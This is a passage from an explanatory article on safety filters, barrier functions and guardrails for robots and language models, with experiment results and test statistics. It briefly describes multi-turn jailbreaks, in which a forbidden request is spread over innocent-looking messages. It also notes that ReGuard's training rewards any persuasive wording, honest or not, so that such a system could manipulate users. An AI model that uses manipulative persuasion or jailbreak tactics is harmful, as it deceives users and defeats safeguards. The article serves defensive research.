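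The two models trained on individual actions are a more useful comparison. One of them did slightly better than ReGuard because its scores already took later consequences into account. Foresight can therefore be taught without the recursion, but this requires another source of forward-looking labels. The language model used as a judge was a poor source. But the model trained on its scores also lacked the simulator's information about outcomes, so its low success rate doesn't isolate the effect of the recursion.

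ReGuard's monitor has a more serious weakness. It approved 99% of the proposed actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but it also approved 44% of those from which the policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

ReGuard then filtered the actions of three Llama models and produced the highest success rate with each. The main comparison was a version of Llama Guard, an existing guardrail, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This version had the fewest failures, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. It didn't help the car reach its goal more often.

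Llama Guard detected danger too late, so giving it a recovery policy helped little. In the earlier example of a car 10 m from a wall at 12 m/s, a monitor that looks half a second ahead would approve the first two steps even with the car braking fully, although the collision was already unavoidable before the first.

The shopping test shows the same problem without any physics. The agent had to get a cart's total below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. One cart contained seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unfiltered Llama model first removed the items at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47.

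The third removal made failure certain. With two removals left, the agent could at best remove the two most expensive items, which would leave a total of $50.99, or $0.99 over budget. Because the cart starts $419.89 over budget, the margin has to be counted only at checkout. Counted this way, the safety value fell from $18.54 before the third removal to −$0.99 after it. The agent finished with a total of $118.98, while ReGuard reduced the same cart to $40.94.

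Across eight starting carts, ReGuard succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o without special training. The original version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence, and a programmer could solve the task with a single rule that removes the five most expensive items.

In the third test, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another Llama model. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering direction, so ReGuard only had to find words that would persuade the driver to follow it. The success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2% when ReGuard intervened only in situations it judged dangerous. For a driver who followed only urgent advice, it rose from 26.4% without advice to 41.6% with it. ReGuard intervened in well over half of the time steps.

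For the driver who needed urgency, ReGuard emphasised the danger and wrote the direction in capital letters. This was appropriate, but the training rewards any wording that gets the driver to comply, honest or not. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that people could misuse models of long-term interaction to manipulate users.

### Guardrails for social situations

Some properties of a conversation are hard to specify. People notice when small talk becomes awkward, for example, but nobody has a formula for making it good. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) proposes using ideas from robot safety in settings such as education, mental health and caregiving. In the paper's system, the Grounded Observer, one model drafts a reply and a separate observer checks it before the user sees it.

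The observer measures features of the reply and the conversation so far, then compares them with human-written rules. In one example, a reply to a frustrated user should have an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03, so it passes if the designer allows a shortfall of 0.05 but not if the limit is 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 fails under both limits, and the observer triggers a new reply or uses a prepared one.

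Ramnauth and colleagues describe three applications and leave the detailed results to earlier papers. In the first, language models told to make small talk gradually went back to offering facts and assistance. An observer with rules about brevity, tone, specificity, coherence and motive kept the conversation more stable than a carefully written prompt did. When the system controlled a robot, rewriting a reply caused a delay that people sometimes interpreted as a thoughtful pause.

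In the second application, adults with autism practised small talk with a robot at home, without a researcher present. The rules were stricter about abrupt changes of topic and emotionally intense language, and looser about the pace of the conversation. The system also had to decide when it was appropriate to start talking. The third application was de-escalating difficult behaviour in schools.

Here, people specify most of the property themselves by dividing good small talk into measurable features and setting a limit for each. The observer can use earlier messages, but it doesn't calculate whether an acceptable reply now will leave an acceptable reply available later. Ramnauth and colleagues propose adding this calculation by having a second model simulate the user's next messages. For example, if a user hints at suicidal thoughts, advice to get some rest might pass a check on tone, but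 the simulated continuations could show the crisis getting worse. The observer would then choose a reply that starts a crisis protocol.

Ramnauth and colleagues also propose something close to a barrier function for a tutoring agent, though they don't claim a formal guarantee. The margin would be the distance between a running score for negativity and its limit, and the tutor would have to become gentler as the margin shrank. But a barrier function also requires that some available action can always keep the margin from falling too fast. Part of the negativity score measures the student's impatience, which could rise no matter what the tutor writes.

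### Barrier functions over dialogue

Barrier functions fit more naturally when the user really is an adversary. In a multi-turn jailbreak, someone tries to obtain forbidden content by spreading the request over several innocent-looking messages. *TRACE* (2026) describes a defence by Hu and colleagues called NBF-LLM, which represents the conversation so far as a list of numbers and trains a neural barrier function on it. NBF-LLM blocks any message that the barrier function predicts would push the conversation into the unsafe region.

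The training data contain about 4,000 dialogues from four attack methods used against GPT-3.5-turbo. Such attacks are a convenient source of labelled failures because researchers can run them without hurting anyone. Planning for the worst case also makes more sense when the user is an attacker than when the user is a child making popcorn. But dialogues with attackers provide little information about ordinary users who gradually get into trouble, and the learned dynamics may not apply to a chatbot that responds differently from GPT-3.5-turbo.

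Other researchers apply barriers to the words within a single text. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes filters that remove candidate words if they would take the text past a limit, such as one on toxicity. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) also uses barrier-based control for text generation, and *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies learned barriers to a model's internal states. Control within one text doesn't require predicting a person, because the language model determines how the text continues. But without predicting what the person will do, it can't detect that "four minutes" is dangerous advice for someone with a metal bowl.

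A guardrail can also track a whole conversation without using control theory. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks changes of topic, accumulated disclosures and weakening refusals, and measures how long a detector takes to detect a problem. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports the lowest safety score in each dialogue, averaged over many dialogues. That minimum is closely related to what a safety value function predicts, and averaging the scores within a dialogue can hide it. If nine replies score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 even though one reply was dangerous.

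### Where the analogy is weakest

Reachability analysis requires a model of what can happen next, and nobody has a trusted model of how a person will react to a message. Bajcsy and Fisac reply that a filter only needs to account for a sufficiently wide range of reactions, not predict the most likely one. This approach has the same drawback as worst-case models of other drivers, which can leave a robot car unable to move. People can also react to a message in far more ways than a driver can control a car. The advice experiment by Pandya and colleagues doesn't resolve these problems, because its driver was a language model with two fixed personalities.

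Harm can also happen long after the conversation. A user might lose her savings years after following bad financial advice, and the chatbot might never receive any record of the loss. Even if a simulator could supply one, discounting could hide the loss. Pandya and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99. In the earlier example, where the margin is 1 until an inevitable failure and −1 afterwards, this factor gives the wrong sign when the failure is 69 or more steps away. A higher factor would give earlier warning but slow training.

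People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Bajcsy and Fisac avoid some of this disagreement by limiting safety to critical needs, since hardly anyone would dispute that a kitchen fire is harmful. But their examples of failure also include psychological harm and social ostracism, which are much harder to define. Ramnauth and colleagues' rules can be adjusted for each user without retraining the language model, whereas ReGuard learns one fixed definition of failure. Pandya and colleagues leave definitions that vary between people to future work.

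Finally, a chatbot has far more possible actions than a car. Llama's vocabulary contains 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, the maximum length of ReGuard's advice. Choosing one token at a time makes the search manageable, and restricting the choice to likely tokens makes it easier. But the driving test needed only one token per action, and in the advice test ReGuard already had the correct direction. The restriction also means that a guardrail trained this way can recover only by writing what the original model was reasonably likely to write, so if that model would almost never tell the child to check her bowl, the guardrail couldn't either.

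## Testing a learned constraint before relying on it

ReGuard's monitor approved 44% of the driving actions after which its recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues could measure this because their simulator showed how each run ended. Builders often have no such simulator for a spill or an uneasy passenger, so they have to test the parts of a constraint separately. The order of the tests matters because a later test can't reveal an earlier fault. For example, a barrier trained on the wrong labels can still satisfy the barrier condition everywhere.

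| Question | Failure that the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence express the intended property? | The network learns a rule that nobody meant |
| Does the latent state contain the necessary information? | A safe and a dangerous situation look the same to the filter |
| Does the condition hold between the training points? | The system leaves the "safe" set at a state that training never sampled |
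| How many safe actions does the filter forbid? | The robot avoids failure only by not doing its task |
| What happens outside the training data? | The filter approves a danger that the recordings never showed |

### Does the evidence express the property?

Demonstrations usually fit many different constraints, and counting those constraints shows how much is still undecided. In one example from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), four demonstrations left 256 possible constraints, one for each way to mark eight states as safe or unsafe. The method reduced these to three by adding trajectories that would have met the demonstrator's objective better but were not taken, each of which must contain an unsafe state.

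Two states remained in doubt. Every trajectory with a lower objective value that passed through one also passed through the other, so presumably one or both were forbidden. More demonstrations of the same kind could not settle this, so someone would have to ask a person about each state directly.

Comfort tests should likewise use cases where the remaining explanations predict different results. If the passenger may either distrust the brakes or just want more room, one test at 15 m/s is more useful than a hundred more at 10 m/s.

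People are also inconsistent. Suppose a passenger judges the same 100 clips on two different days and changes her answer on 12 of them. A barrier that disagrees with her on 12 of 100 new clips may be about as accurate as her labels allow.

### Does the latent state contain the information?

Correct labels don't help if the robot's sensors can't detect what the labels describe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. They trained one latent safety filter on colour video and another on colour video plus infrared images, which show heat. The labels for both came from the infrared camera.

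The policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift the pan before it overheated. The filter did this in all 20 trials with infrared, but failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials with colour alone.

Kim and colleagues propose a test that could reveal this problem before anyone uses the filter. It estimates how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y, as a share of the original uncertainty:

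[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Training a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measuring how far its predicted probabilities are from the labels in held-out recordings gives an estimate of H(Y | X). The test was applied to the wax task and to a second task, in which the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice and must not spill any.

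| Input | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: information | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 22% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 80% | 97% | 22% | 84% |
| Both | 85% | 98% | 97% | 99.5% |

An accuracy of 87% would not show that the wax filter is useful. If 85 of 100 images are safe, always answering "safe" is 85% accurate but provides no information. The information score shows much more clearly how a filter compares with that constant answer. The score is only a lower bound, because a linear classifier may miss information that a more complex network could use. The wax estimate also came from just 40 recordings, only a tenth of which were used for evaluation.

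The rice task passes this test, but colour video shows only whether rice has spilled, not whether the closed bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this error occurred only once.

A second test is therefore needed to compare the world model's predictions several steps ahead with what happened. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the project page for this research, calls the first test the latent state test and the second the latent dynamics test. For the wax, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one of these errors, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan. Such predictions give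 a filter little basis for lifting the pan, which may explain the 85% failure rate.

Kim and colleagues suggest training with the extra sensor even if the robot will later have only a colour camera, so that the model learns visual signs of heat such as melting. For failures that the model can't predict reliably, they adjust the filter's threshold to match the model's prediction errors. Both remedies made the robot safer and more cautious.

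### Does the condition hold between the training points?

A barrier can have a low training loss and still be invalid. An average violation of 0.001 could mean a violation of 0.001 at every state, or a violation of 10 at one state in 10,000 and none elsewhere, and that one state might come just before a crash.

The loss can also fall without any improvement in the barrier. For the braking car, the faulty candidate B = d has a violation of 8 at 2 m and 10 m/s. Dividing B by 1,000 reduces the violation to 0.008, but B is still positive at the same states. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, warn that training can shrink a barrier towards zero while still breaking the condition. They prevent this by dividing B by its average over a fixed sample of safe states, so that its overall scale no longer matters. The fixed margins ε in the three-term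 barrier loss also discourage shrinking.

A stronger check is to search for a counterexample. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. For one barrier trained on samples, it found a state where the condition fails, and the system left its safe set in 43% of simulated runs.

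The solver needs equations for the system, and for a bag of sweets seen through a camera, the learned world model provides the only ones. People who build such filters mostly have to rely on sampling, and they need to decide which states and actions to sample.

### Which errors matter

A filter doesn't have to be right about every action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, study filters that choose the permitted action closest to the policy's own. They define a critical set for each policy, which contains the unsafe state-action pairs at least as close to the policy's choice as the nearest safe action is.

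Suppose a learned constraint permits the nearest safe action in every state from which failure is avoidable. Massiani and colleagues prove that the filter then makes the same choices as one with perfect knowledge if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set. If the constraint permits a critical action, that action is at least as close as the nearest safe one, so the filter may choose it. If it permits no critical action, the filter must choose a safe action, because every unsafe action still permitted is farther away than the nearest safe one.

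Suppose the braking car is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Unless it brakes at about 2 m/s² or harder during the next step, a collision becomes unavoidable. If the policy coasts, the critical set at this state contains all weaker braking, coasting, and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². A learned constraint could wrongly permit acceleration at 3 m/s² and wrongly forbid braking at 5 m/s², and the filter would still correctly brake at 2 m/s². But if a new policy accelerates at 3 m/s², the same filter will allow that.

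Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action. They learned the constraint by following the policy with the current filter and updating the constraint after each result. Learning took 196 steps, during which the craft failed four times. The final constraint underestimated the set of safe state-action pairs by 43%, yet the filtered actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most. With a policy that acted at random, every action leading to unavoidable failure was critical, so the learned constraint had to cover nearly the whole safe set, and it fell short by 9%.

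A test that samples states and actions evenly can therefore be misleading. The hovering craft's constraint would score badly because of harmless errors, while a constraint with a much better score could still permit a single action that causes a crash. It is more informative to run the policy with its filter and, in the states it reaches, check the actions between the one the policy proposes and the nearest safe one.

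The critical set moves when the policy changes, as Massiani and colleagues note, so a new policy requires a new test. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) found that changing the controller had a large effect in a simulated navigation task with camera images. With in-distribution barriers as filters, the robot collided in 10% of runs when its controller had learned by imitating safe recordings, and in 80% when it used a simple controller that headed for the goal. They explain that an unverified barrier often violates the barrier condition for some actions, and that the controller determines which actions the filter has to check.

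### How many safe actions does the filter forbid?

A filter that forbids everything never misses a danger. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how much unnecessary caution a filter needs because it can't distinguish situations that share a latent state.

Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states into clusters and similar actions into bins, and call each combination a cell. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. For example:

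| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

The overlap here is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells B and C to stop all ten dangerous actions, so it also refuses 40 of the 100 safe ones. The same counting argument proves that any such filter that accepts no recorded dangerous action must refuse a share of the safe actions at least as large as the overlap.

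This requirement is strict. If the filter were allowed to miss one danger in ten, it could accept cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe actions. A single wrong label could also make the overlap much larger.

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs. The first trains a classifier on top of an unchanged world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels.

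The designs were tested on a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze. Only the camera showed where a block stood in the maze. An action counted as dangerous if the ball touched a wall or the block during five pushes, or while braking afterwards. The data were 3,000 recordings of random actions.

The researchers collected one dangerous action from each of 598 held-out recordings. To compare the filters fairly, they used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of new dangerous actions from the same source. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

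| Result | Classifier on world model | Labels in world model's training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached with a planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

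With the separate encoder, the filter refused about half as many safe actions for the same rate of missed dangers. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all its runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of runs ended at a wall, but the filters often stopped the ball before it reached its goal.

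The table also shows that a low overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one kind of danger. Walls caused most of the dangers, so the first filter met the 2% limit even though its latent state contained almost no information about the block. But it accepted 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused. A builder who cares about a rare kind of failure needs to count that kind separately.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with 50 clusters of latent states and 37% with 200. It would be zero if each cell contained only one action. The overlap can rank latent states at the same cell size, but it isn't a minimum for real filters, because a real filter can make different decisions within a cell.

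A classifier can still refuse many safe actions when the latent state contains all the relevant information, because the form of that information also affects how well the classifier can use it. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the exact positions and speeds, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder.

The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, and each of the two weaker designs was trained only once. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to the planner's choices. People would also find it difficult to supply the labels, which indicate whether braking after an action would still prevent a collision. Here, the labels came from testing the braking in a simulator.

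### What happens outside the training data?

To test how a filter handles something new, a builder needs to hold out a whole kind of situation, such as one brand of bag, one driver or one policy, rather than a random sample of recordings. Training can also make the barrier more cautious in unfamiliar states.

The in-distribution barrier does this by assuming that unfamiliar means unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai's conservative barrier only lowers the scores of unfamiliar states. The method assumes control-affine dynamics, which it can learn from the data, and recordings with both safe and unsafe states labelled. From each safe recorded state, it draws random actions, predicts the next states and adds this term to the loss:

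τ ln Σ exp(B/τ).

The sum runs over the predicted states, and the result is a smooth version of the highest B among them. Reducing this result lowers B most where it is highest. If B is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 at three predicted states and τ is 0.7, those states receive 48%, 31% and 20% of the downward push. Other terms in the loss keep B positive at the recorded safe states.

In the camera-based navigation task, Tabbara and Sibai tried each filter with three controllers, for 50 runs each. The averages were as follows (the unfiltered figures cover only two of the controllers):

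| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 60.0% | 14.0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 96.0% | 34.7% |
| Conservative barrier | 79.3% | 1.3% |

The conservative term made no difference in a simpler version where the robot knew its exact position, since there were no collisions with either the ordinary or the conservative barrier in 500 runs per controller. The conservative term helped again with a simulated swimming robot that had to stay below a speed limit. The average violation score was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the ordinary barrier and 0.59 with the conservative one.

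Tabbara and Sibai also trained a barrier for the swimmer that treated every state reached by a random action as unsafe. The violation score rose above 6.6, so this filter was far worse than using no filter. This extreme version of "unfamiliar means unsafe" gives conflicting labels to almost identical states. In all these tests, the researchers could specify what counted as failure. They don't claim a formal guarantee for their method.

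Yu and colleagues' method fills in missing labels. It labels a state safe only if the best action from that state leads to one that the barrier rates as safe and that resembles the labelled data. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe. This reduces the labelling needed, but if the original labels are for the wrong property, it spreads the mistake to more states.

### Monitoring a barrier during use

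A barrier that passes every test can become invalid later if, for example, a motor wears out. Cao and colleagues propose a monitor that checks for evidence of this while the robot is running. They use a barrier, B, for systems with random disturbances, where lower values are safer. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B.

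The monitor in effect bets that B will rise. It starts with a score M of 1 and updates it after every step:

new M = M × [1 + λ × (change in B)].

The stake λ can depend only on what has already happened and is at most 1/B, so M cannot become negative. If the barrier is valid, no way of choosing the stakes can make M grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor therefore raises an alarm when M reaches 20. This guarantee holds no matter how often someone checks M, which is why the test is called "anytime-valid". Repeating an ordinary significance test after every step would cause more false alarms.

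If the stake is always 1/B, then M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. A barrier that starts at 0.02 triggers the alarm at 0.4, but one that starts at 0.1 would have to reach 2, and the robot may have left the safe set before then. Cao and colleagues therefore raise the stake after B has been rising and bet nothing after it has been falling.

In simulation with a valid barrier, the monitor ran 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. The highest false-alarm rate from any state was 0.9%, below the 5% limit. With the barrier the solver had shown to be invalid, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe set from 42.9% to 22.7%.

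They also monitored a robot-arm policy while rotating its commands or pushing its hand off course. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With alarms set to stop the arm, it left in 19. In many of the missed cases, the arm was outside within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Stopping the arm also did not help it finish its task, which it did in only about 6% of runs.

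Cao and colleagues used a lower threshold at the start of each run in the robot-arm test to get earlier alarms. This weakened the guarantee, raising the false-alarm limit from the nominal 10% to 27% according to their formula. No fault-free run in the test raised an alarm.

The monitor's guarantee covers false alarms, not missed faults, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the barrier is valid. The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so over 100 runs with a 5% limit, even a valid barrier could cause about five false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, the limit for each run would have to be 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and delays detection.

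Finally, the monitor tests only whether B tends to rise, so it can't reveal that someone has drawn the safe set wrongly.

### What a small number of runs can show

Tests of a complete system often consist of a few dozen runs. In the block-lifting test of the latent safety filter, the arm failed in 18 of 50 runs without the filter (approximate 95% interval for the failure rate: 24–50%) and 10 of 50 with it (11–33%).

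These overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to estimate the difference directly. The estimate is 16 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 33, so the filter might prevent most of the failures or have no effect. If the true failure rates are 36% and 20%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 120 runs with the filter and 120 without it.

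A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If a system fails in 1% of runs, the probability of 300 independent runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. The conservative barrier had no collisions in 50 camera-based runs with one controller, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. To show that failures occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, a builder would need about 30,000 clean runs.

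These calculations assume that the runs are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. Suppose ten passengers each take 30 rides and none complains. If comfort depends mainly on the person, this is closer to ten observations than to 300. With no complaints from ten randomly chosen people, the share who would be uncomfortable could still be as high as 26%. If all ten were colleagues of the engineer, the result would be weak evidence about anyone else.

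More runs under the old conditions narrow the interval for Skittles bags, but the filter can still fail with a stiffer M&M's bag. When the passengers change, a builder has to repeat the first test and check whether the labels match what the new passengers mean by comfort.
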